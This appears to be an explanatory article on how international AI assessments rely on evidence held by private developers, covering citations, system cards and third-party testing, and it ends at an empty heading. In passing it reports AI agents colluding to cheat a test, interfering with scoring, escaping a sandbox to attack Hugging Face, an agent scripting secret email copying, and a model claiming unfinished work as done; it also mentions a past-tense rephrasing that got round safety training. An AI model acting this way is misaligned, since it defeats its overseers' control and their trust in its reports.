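# How international AI assessments depend on evidence held by private developers

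## What international AI assessments do and what developers keep private

An international AI assessment is a report in which an expert body, with members or nominees from many countries, summarises current knowledge about artificial intelligence. Its main readers are governments. The two most important at present are the *International AI Safety Report* and the assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United Nations General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. Both assessments deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text and code, analyse images and do many other kinds of work.

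Members of both bodies read and weigh evidence that other people have produced, then report where scientists agree and disagree. Neither body trains models or runs experiments, so both depend on what others make available. The companies that train general-purpose models (*developers*) hold much of the evidence about their own products, especially about *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given time. They know what data went into a model, how it did in internal tests and what went wrong during development. This *developer-held evidence* reaches an assessor only if the developer publishes it, lets an outsider test the model, or has to report it by law.

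### Who writes the assessments and who reviews them

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. Over 30 people from universities, research institutes and think tanks wrote it, and none lists a developer as an employer. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate and kept full discretion over the text. They describe the report as "a synthesis of the existing research".

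Developers take part in the review stage. Bengio and colleagues name 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside about 30 civil-society organisations. A company's staff can therefore correct a mistake about their own model before publication, but they have no veto, since the writers may ignore their advice. The procedure the writers describe does not require reviewers to hand over test results or datasets that the writers lack.

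The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a Preliminary Report in July 2026, about five months after its members were selected. In a press release on 1 July 2026, the Panel promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. UN staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

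Joëlle Barral, the member from France and one of the Panel's authors, is an executive at the AI developer Google DeepMind, as The Straits Times noted in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her seat gives the Panel first-hand knowledge of how such a company works, but presumably not access to her employer's files, since she serves as an individual. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the Panel and donors who financed companies that the Panel has assessed. Such ties would bear on the Panel's impartiality, but they would not change what its members can see.

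Bengio and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN Panel. When both bodies make the same point, they may not have reached it independently.

No new edition of the Safety Report seems to have appeared since February 2026. On 21 September 2026, the UN Panel released an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief concerns a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools with little supervision) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned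 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system that summer. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

The brief shows how quickly an international body can now respond to an event. It also shows especially clearly how such bodies depend on evidence held by private developers, because the event took place largely on one company's computers.

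### What the assessors themselves write about the gap

Both bodies are open about the problem. Bengio and colleagues first raise it when explaining how developers build general-purpose AI. They write that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers generally know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most of the advanced models. They single out *internal deployment*, a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it publicly. They also acknowledge that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets and intellectual property.

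They return to the matter in their chapter on risk management, where "information asymmetries" are one of four groups of obstacles for policymakers. They write that even if scientists closed every basic gap in their understanding of AI, developers would still have critical information that outsiders lack: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. They also state in that chapter that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. They conclude only that policymakers "sometimes lack" data that would help them decide.

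The UN Panel's Preliminary Report says that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel writes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill until there is rigorous independent testing of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face. The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for this passage, so its blunter wording rests on the same evidence as that report's.

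Near its end, the Preliminary Report lists areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, from labour markets to the supply chain for AI chips. Oddly, the list does not include developers' non-disclosure, and the next steps that follow (more briefs, consultations, work with the scientific community) include no plan for obtaining the evidence companies hold. The Panel calls its list a set of examples, so the omission may not mean much.

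The Panel cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for the previous year's figures, the research organisation Epoch AI counted a model as notable if it met at least one of several criteria, including a record score on a benchmark (a standard test), more than 1,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or training costs above $1 million. The 91% is a share of models and does not measure how much evidence is secret. Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and study it. The figure does support the Panel's inference that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards, access and the threshold for release, and those firms also hold the records of their decisions.

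### What developers hold

Training data is the most familiar example of what developers keep private. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering this data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so whether and how thoroughly a developer filtered it matters a great deal to an assessor judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers rarely give these details, because a good dataset is a competitive advantage and publishing its contents could make a model easier to attack. As Bengio and colleagues point out, secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Without access to the data, an assessor also can't check whether it included the questions of a public test, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. Most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap.

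Developers also keep some models unreleased. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the July break-in mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". A year earlier, an unreleased experimental model from the same company had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Outsiders know of these two models because of an accident and a notable success, and such events are not a dependable way to find out what models exist. A company may hold a model back because it is unfinished, or because each additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse. A survey of "current capabilities" that relies on public models is therefore somewhat behind the real frontier, and nobody outside the companies can measure how far behind.

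Even when a model is public, its developer holds a version that the public cannot use. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Asking such a model dangerous questions shows how well it refuses, but measuring how much help the underlying model could give requires a version with the safeguards switched off. The case for keeping that version private is very strong, because the safeguards exist to prevent public access to it. Yet assessors need to know what would happen if the safeguards failed, as they sometimes do. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

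Tests leave behind a *transcript*, the full record of what a model wrote and did. The Hugging Face incident gives an idea of the scale. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had happened inside OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, summarise their finding that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together on a message board to cheat on the task, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Reports of the UN Panel's brief, such as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, give the same number of agents and put their traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief also identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling,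 monitoring and response. An outsider could establish little of this without OpenAI's records or somebody's account of them. Jackson and Ford were more alarmed by the limits of the outside investigation than by what it found.

Companies can cite real risks in publishing transcripts. Transcripts contain the test questions, which become useless once later models have trained on them, and may contain working methods of attack. But without transcripts, an assessor cannot tell how a model got its score. The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that some of OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the scoring.

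The same article mentions that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. If the agents had simply given up, outsiders would probably not have heard of those faulty tasks. Developers have various unpublished tests, including some that broke, some that gave awkward results, and some that nobody had time to write up. There are decent reasons to withhold some of them, since a broken test's score would mislead and a test of an abandoned product may reveal business plans. But these reasons are weaker than those for restricting access to a model without safeguards, and the loss is serious because an assessor who reads six reassuring results cannot tell how many other tests the developer ran.

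Once a model is on the market, its developer also has the usage logs. Much of what assessors know about how criminals and hackers use AI comes from these logs. Bengio and colleagues, for example, rely on security analyses by AI companies when they write that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Privacy is the obvious reason for keeping the logs closed, because they hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Without them, assessors can cite documented cases of a kind of misuse but can't say how often it happens. The Panel suggests that developers could supply usage patterns in anonymous, aggregated form, and notes that no common standard exists for analysing them in a way that protects privacy. Developers of models with downloadable weights cannot see how people use those models, so they have no logs to share.

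Incident records are even harder to do without, because the most instructive incidents may have no effect outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim who could notice it. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier that only the company could have known about, because nothing had left its systems. Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’* that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. A developer has reason to delay disclosure while a security hole is open or an investigation is under way. Until the developer discloses such near misses, assessors see only the accidents that reached a third party and cannot estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

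Finally, developers can measure how far AI speeds up their own research, such as by recording what share of their code a model writes or how long a project takes with and without its help. Competitors would learn from these numbers where a company stands and what it plans to do next. The numbers also bear on the largest uncertainty in the Safety Report, which presents scenarios for 2030 ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Staff estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. In one study the report cites, experienced programmers believed that AI made them faster on complex coding tasks, but it slowed them down by 19%.

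### How a test result reaches an assessor

Most of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from tests. When a developer tests its own model, for example to learn whether it can break into a computer network, the test is called a *first-party evaluation*. The developer places the model in a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test (Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" for much the same thing). The developer then tries to bring out the most the model can do, with better prompts, more tools or further training, which is called *elicitation*. Performance depends heavily on the exact prompt and examples, so a low score may mean that the model is incapable or that the testers did not try hard enough. For the same reason, it is very difficult to prove with confidence that a model cannot do something.

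The developer then chooses what to put in the *system card*, the document it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many readers will see no other account of the test.

An outside body can also run the test, which makes it a *third-party evaluation*. Without the developer's help, the outsiders work with whatever a paying customer can buy. If the developer cooperates, they may get *privileged access* to an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards switched off, or internal records. Some questions cannot be answered without such access. The UN Panel gives the example of a detector that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. An outsider can assess such a detector on a closed model only if the company provides access to the model's internals.

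Developers often have reason to attach conditions to access. Under *confidential access*, outsiders see more than the public does but agree not to publish part of it. This helps the evaluators more than it helps an international panel that synthesises published work, because the panel still gets only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

The remaining safeguard is *replication*, in which someone independently repeats the test to see whether the result holds. Almost no one can afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Repeating a test is far cheaper, but it requires the same model, harness and questions, and the developer may have withheld all three.

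## Where the assessments' citations come from

The Safety Report and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report each end with a numbered list of sources. Every entry names an author or publisher, so readers can roughly measure how far the two bodies rely on developers. Readers can also trace an individual claim to whoever first made it, which is slower but more revealing.

### The asterisks in the Safety Report

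Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside references they call "industry-affiliated". A paper gets one if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. A paper with equal numbers of company and university authors therefore gets no asterisk, and neither does one that academics wrote with a company's money or data.

By hand count, 97 of the first 344 entries (28%) have an asterisk. The numbering follows the order of the text, so this sample covers the chapters on how developers build general-purpose AI, what it can do and how it may develop by 2030, plus the first part of the discussion of malicious use. It ends before the sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where the share could be quite different because developers' own tests matter most in those areas.

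Within the sample, the share varies widely by subject. Of the 281 entries on how models work, what they can do and where they are heading, 92 have an asterisk (33%). Of the 63 on deepfakes, fraud and manipulation, 5 do (8%). This makes sense because a police force or a university can study a fake video without help from the company whose model made it, but needs that company's help to study how the model was trained.

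Many of the references with an asterisk matter little as evidence. Of the first 39 entries, 31 have an asterisk, and most of those are a company's own document about a product that the report mentions as an example, which is hard to do without citing the product's maker. These products include OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and Google's video generator Veo 3.

Bengio and colleagues also apply their rule unevenly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a paper on its R1 model in 2025, and largely the same team published a version in the journal *Nature* later that year. The list includes both, but only the company's version has an asterisk. This looks like a pattern, because none of the 97 entries with an asterisk is a journal article or conference paper. The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked for Google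 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. A few entries have an asterisk they shouldn't, such as a survey on deepfakes by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. On balance, 28% is probably a few percentage points too low.

The rule also leaves out non-profit organisations, even those that work closely with frontier models. METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks, published at least 6 of the 344 entries. Epoch AI, which collects data on models, chips and test scores, published at least 20, and none of these 26 entries has an asterisk.

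### The UN Panel's reference list

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not mark industry sources, but readers can sort its 386 references by hand. The numbers below are approximate and include works that the Panel lists more than once. A *preprint* is a paper posted online before or without *peer review*, in which other specialists check a paper for a journal or conference.

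| Kind of source | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers' own pages and papers | 21 | 5% |
| METR and Epoch AI | 9 | 2% |
| Other preprints | 41 | 11% |
| Journal and conference papers | 158 | 41% |
| Everything else, such as UN documents, think-tank reports and news | 157 | 41% |

On these numbers, the UN Panel looks far less dependent on developers than the Safety Report. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject matter, because the Panel also covers farming, schools, health care, children's rights and neglected languages, where universities and public agencies do much of the research. Of the Panel's 21 developer references, 12 are in a single box on the history of open-source AI, and they do little more than show that particular models exist.

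The categories also overlap. Four of the "other preprints" have an asterisk in the Safety Report's list, including the paper on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, counts as a conference paper here, although OpenAI researchers wrote it.

When one assessment cites another, readers can also lose track of which claims came from a developer. The UN Panel, citing the Safety Report, writes that several AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Safety Report's own reference list includes Google DeepMind's announcement of its result, marked with an asterisk, and a news article from *Nature*. A reader who checks only the UN Panel's list sees a citation of independent experts.

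### Claims that rest on one company

Counting references gives each one the same weight, so the dozen developer references in the box on open-source AI count twelve times as much as a single reference behind an important claim. The UN Panel makes one such claim when it writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It adds that this creates a feedback loop, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress, and that faster progress makes a loss of control more likely. Its only source for the 75% is a Google blog post by chief executive Sundar Pichai about momentum in the company's cloud business, so a statement about developers in general comes from one executive at one company. The number also depends on what Google counts as generated code, such as whether it includes short completions that a programmer accepts while typing.

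The Panel's box on cyber capabilities, which contains some of the most striking results in its report, cites only three sources: Anthropic's announcement of a project that uses its Mythos model for defence, an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and a 2025 update to the Safety Report. According to the box, an AI model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times without detecting a problem. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best models of 2026 scored 83.1%, compared with 22.6% a year earlier.

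These results differ a lot in how far outsiders can check them. The people who maintain OpenBSD or Firefox can confirm a reported flaw without using the model, and other programmers can inspect the correction. Repeating the CyberGym test requires the model, and the Panel notes that developers had given access only to selected organisations. The evidence for the flaws is therefore considerably stronger, even though a developer may be the source in both cases.

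An assessment can also rely on non-profit sources more than their share of its references would indicate. METR and Epoch AI together account for 2% of the UN Panel's references, but Epoch AI is the source for three of the six figures in the Panel's report: one on test scores, one on the acceleration of AI capabilities, and one on the industry's spending and revenue.

### Where the doubling time comes from

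The UN Panel writes in its executive summary that "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It adds that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and then draws implications for all industries.

The two ends of this range lead to very different task lengths within two years. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over two years, it grows by a factor of about 11 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of 64 if it is four months. A system that can now do one-hour tasks would then be able to do tasks of about 11 hours in the first case, and of 64 hours, or more than one and a half working weeks, in the second.

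The sentence has no reference number, so a reader has to look for its origin elsewhere in the report. A later chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024. These would normally round to seven and five, so the "four" is either loosely rounded or from another measurement. The Panel adapted the chart from a page on Epoch AI's website, and Epoch AI used measurements by METR.

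METR's measurements began with a paper by Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, which is almost certainly the "one study". The Panel lists it as published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It also lists METR's March 2025 blog post on the study and a METR web page with newer results, so three of the nine references to METR and Epoch AI are to the same line of research.

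METR assembled the tasks from software engineering and research and rated each by how long it takes a human expert. It then has AI models attempt them. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working. The doubling time comes from plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fitting a trend.

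So a non-profit organisation put the test together, and the models came from developers, who decide whether METR can test one before its release.

The peer review covers less than the citation suggests. NeurIPS reviewers assessed the paper by Kwa and colleagues, including its method, but not the chart on Epoch AI's website. The doubling time of 4.6 months, the more alarming of the two figures, probably has not been peer reviewed. METR first published the study in March 2025, only five months after the start of the period with the faster trend, so much of the evidence for that figure must be newer than the study.

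### Is METR "developer-adjacent"?

A week after the Preliminary Report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised its use of such evidence in a paper titled *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They agree with the UN Panel that developers assessing the safety of their own systems is a problem, but object that the Panel's "own capability claims rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are the benchmark scores and the doubling time.

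Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it corrects for the origin of this evidence, publish its method for weighing sources, and state its confidence in consistent language. They do not ask it to exclude the evidence, and they do not oppose the project. One of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

The charge that the evidence is "developer-produced" is fair for the share of code that AI writes and for much of the box on cyber capabilities, but less clearly right for the benchmark scores. The UN Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The Panel cites Scale AI for the first test and Epoch AI for the second, and neither organisation trains frontier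 models. But it labels its chart of these scores "best published score" and does not explain who ran each test, so readers can't tell which scores, if any, came from developers. This supports the demand for more explanation, even if the charge is too broad.

"Developer-adjacent" is harder to test, because Tucker and colleagues do not define it. The term fits Scale AI well enough, since Scale AI sells training data to developers. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside the company's page on Humanity's Last Exam.

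METR is harder to classify. Tucker and colleagues cite its doubling time without naming it, and they give no evidence about its funding or the terms of its access to models. Calling METR "adjacent" would be fair if it depended on developers' money, or if its access agreements let developers decide which results it may publish. Needing a developer's permission to test an unreleased model is a weaker reason. Government testers need that permission too, and if needing it made a tester "adjacent", hardly anyone who has tested the newest models would count as independent.

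METR's publications give some reason to trust it. It ran the study, mentioned earlier, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. That result was unwelcome for companies that sell AI coding tools and awkward for METR, whose time horizons suggest rapid progress in the same field. METR later published a post on how to reconcile the two findings.

A developer can still have influence without any formal say over results. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has a reason not to annoy the company, even if nobody pressures it. But treating METR's measurements as a developer's own would be a mistake. Labelling each result would be more useful than labelling each organisation. The UN Panel could note beside a score who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the model was on the market at the time.

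### What peer review would and would not catch

A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would have had very little to tell governments about the strongest models, because peer review is too slow for the newest ones. METR published its time-horizon study in March 2025, and the UN Panel dates the conference version to 2026, at least nine months later. With a doubling time of 4.6 months, the time horizon of the best models nearly quadruples in nine months. Anthropic announced its results with Mythos on 7 April 2026, less than three months before the Preliminary Report came out, and few journals could have reviewed them in that time.

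The reply is weaker for claims that are a year or two old. Developers can submit their work to journals, as DeepSeek did with its R1 paper, which *Nature* published within the year.

Reviewers are good at finding faults that are visible in the text, and the Preliminary Report has several. The UN Panel describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for Firefox, from a baseline of 20–30 a month to 423 in April 2026, but those figures give an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%. For the claim that people are losing the ability to tell authentic media from generated media, the report cites a paper on how code-writing models memorise their training data. This is probably a numbering error, since a nearly identical sentence later in the report cites the preceding entry in the reference list. A reviewer might also have asked for a source for the doubling time, and for evidence from a second company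 before accepting a claim about "AI developers".

The Panel had only about three months between its first meeting and the report, and it says wider consultation with external experts is still to come. It may therefore correct some of these errors in its next report, and none of them changes a main conclusion.

Peer review is much worse at finding what an author has left out. Reviewers normally read the manuscript and whatever data come with it. They have no more access than other outsiders to a developer's unreported tests, training data and closed models. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so sceptical readers could at least run the model themselves. If Google submitted its 75% figure to a journal, reviewers could make the company define AI-generated code, but they would still have to take its word for the count.

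## What developers publish in system cards

Some system cards are now as long as a book. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) has more than 300 pages. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public with *classifiers*, programs that detect requests about subjects such as biology and hacking and either block them or pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it.

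Some developers publish less in their system cards than others. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

### How a developer makes a card

A developer first decides which abilities would be dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and writes these down as *thresholds*. It chooses where to set each threshold and when to revise it. Anthropic keeps its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers can follow this step fairly well, because the policy is public and they can compare its versions. In a footnote to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that it has revised one threshold since version 2.2 and believes several past models would meet the new one. But readers don't see which other wordings the company considered.

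The developer then chooses the tests and the scores that will count as worrying. In two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first and 0.91 on the second, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 0.75 on both. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to the newer model's shorter answers, which skip small steps that earn points, rather than to a real loss of ability. Readers can judge that explanation only from the tests that Anthropic reports.

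Elicitation is harder to judge from outside. In one of the biology tests, Mythos 5 had to predict how well RNA sequences (chains of a molecule related to DNA) would work and then design better ones. Anthropic first gave the model two hours. In a second version, Anthropic gave it 24 hours, doubled the amount of text it could process and supplied eight reports from earlier attempts. The model did better in the second version on three of the four measures. Anthropic published both sets of results, but readers can't know what a third set-up would have produced. Outside testers face the same difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed a useful technique.

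The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. Anthropic used an earlier version, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, for the trials in which people planned biological or chemical attacks. It used the final model for an exercise on defending crops against disease. It did not directly compare the two versions but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

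To interpret the evidence, specialists at Anthropic write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues, and an executive with the title Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic publishes the decision and the main arguments for it but not the comments, so readers cannot tell whether any of the specialists disagreed.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods. Anthropic disclosed little about the data in the system card beyond having used a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material, which it cleaned and filtered.

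### Mythos 5 and new kinds of weapon

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

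These conclusions are consistent because the higher threshold requires a model to be able to replace experts, not just help them. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of success. If the policy had set the threshold at that kind of help, the same evidence would have put the model over it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a definition that Anthropic wrote, though anyone can read and dispute it.

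The card contains a good deal of evidence from trials and automated tests.

| Test | Set-up | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-disease exercise | Six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, for 16 hours | Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs with one |
| Biological attack scenarios | Five teams of three | Moderate to high help at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
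| New chemical agents | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help overall, and "significant" help compared with the internet-only group |
| RNA prediction and design | Eight attempts, compared with 57 skilled people | Above the 90th percentile of people in prediction and the 75th in design |
| Virus-shell prediction | Eight attempts in each of five conditions | The best median of the models tested, with no human comparison |

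Anthropic considers the plant-disease exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might cross the threshold. Six pairs had to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, and the generalists' success suggested that the model had made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. But every pair had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. One more strong pair of specialists would also have changed the ranking. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured this.

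Anthropic relied mainly on two weaknesses in the model as evidence that it had not crossed the threshold. Reviewers found that the model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely came up with anything really new. Its judgement was also poor, and it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. The company also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI often does worse in real work than in tests. It admits that it knows this effect best from software engineering. Assuming the same effect in biology seems reasonable, but it is still a guess, and it pushed the decision towards "not crossed".

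The card does not include the attack plans, the conversations behind them or the reviewers' individual scores. Publishing the plans would be dangerous, but a table of average scores would be much less dangerous and more informative than words like "moderate".

Ordinary customers can do very little to check the conclusion. If they ask Fable 5 about advanced biology, they get either a refusal or an answer from the older Opus 4.8, so they would be testing the wrong model. A vetted user of Mythos 5 could repeat a virology quiz from two outside organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, on which the model scored 0.56 and experts averaged 0.22, but that quiz is relevant to known weapons. Repeating the RNA test would require unpublished sequences from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and the trials would need new teams of biologists and chemists. For now, the best outside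 checks are probably Dyno's grading of the RNA results and the consulting firm Deloitte's own expert review.

Some of the missing evidence does not exist. Before the launch, Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work in a laboratory, so an international panel with full access to the company's files would not find the answer.

### Opus 5.5 and the speed of research

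Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) states that the model is far from being able to replace these staff, and that the company's internal measures show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development.

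In that phrase, "sustained" excludes a short burst, "AI-attributable" excludes gains from more chips or staff, and "2×" excludes a 1.8× speedup. The statement could therefore be true even if AI makes research much faster.

Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July. It had explained its reasoning at more length in June, in the card for Mythos 5. By then, automated tests were no longer useful for ruling out danger, because Mythos 5 beat the top human standard on all but one of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the company was now going on "vibes".

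Anthropic also described other evidence in the Mythos 5 system card. Its staff had used the model extensively, and the company drew examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. These figures are useful, but the card has no comparable ones for human engineers, who also make such mistakes. Claude searched the records for problems, and Anthropic then chose which examples to publish.

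Anthropic also combines many test scores into an index adapted from one by Epoch AI. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (uncertainty range 157.3 to 165.4) and Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). Both were above the older trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic interprets as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. If AI were speeding up its own development, the gap should have kept growing. But the two ranges mostly overlap and the models were released only about two months apart, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Outsiders can follow Epoch AI's public index, but Anthropic's scores are not comparable with it because they come from internal test results.

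The most direct and least visible evidence is Anthropic's internal measures, which combine estimates of staff productivity with records of how much work AI does. In the June card, Anthropic says that full transparency about these measures is difficult "for competitive reasons", although it had published some of them in an article. It also concludes that the speedup is "well short" of a sustained doubling, but gives no number.

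Before Opus 5.5's September release, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing the model on five tasks. It examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or would now do so, but did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic then described the outside findings as consistent with its own. That description may well be accurate, but someone who read only the executive summary could easily think METR had verified compliance with a threshold.

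METR was already working on a much deeper review, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that the review had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and reports that METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

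The September statement could still have been literally true. If the total speedup is 2× and AI accounts for slightly more than half of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to a little over 1.5×. Mowshowitz recalls that the Opus 5.5 card contained an estimate of at least 1.5×. But he quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". The disagreement may be more about how much acceleration counts as dramatic than about the measurements.

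Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at public models could still interpret the data as one jump followed by progress at the old rate, much as Anthropic had described it in June. Adding the internal models ruled out that interpretation. An assessor who carefully analysed every public model would probably have reached this more reassuring conclusion and had no way to notice the error.

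Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis in METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to make faster progress. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since faster progress at other companies is part of the risk that METR was studying. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including how the company measures up against its policy.

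### The R&D Automation Index

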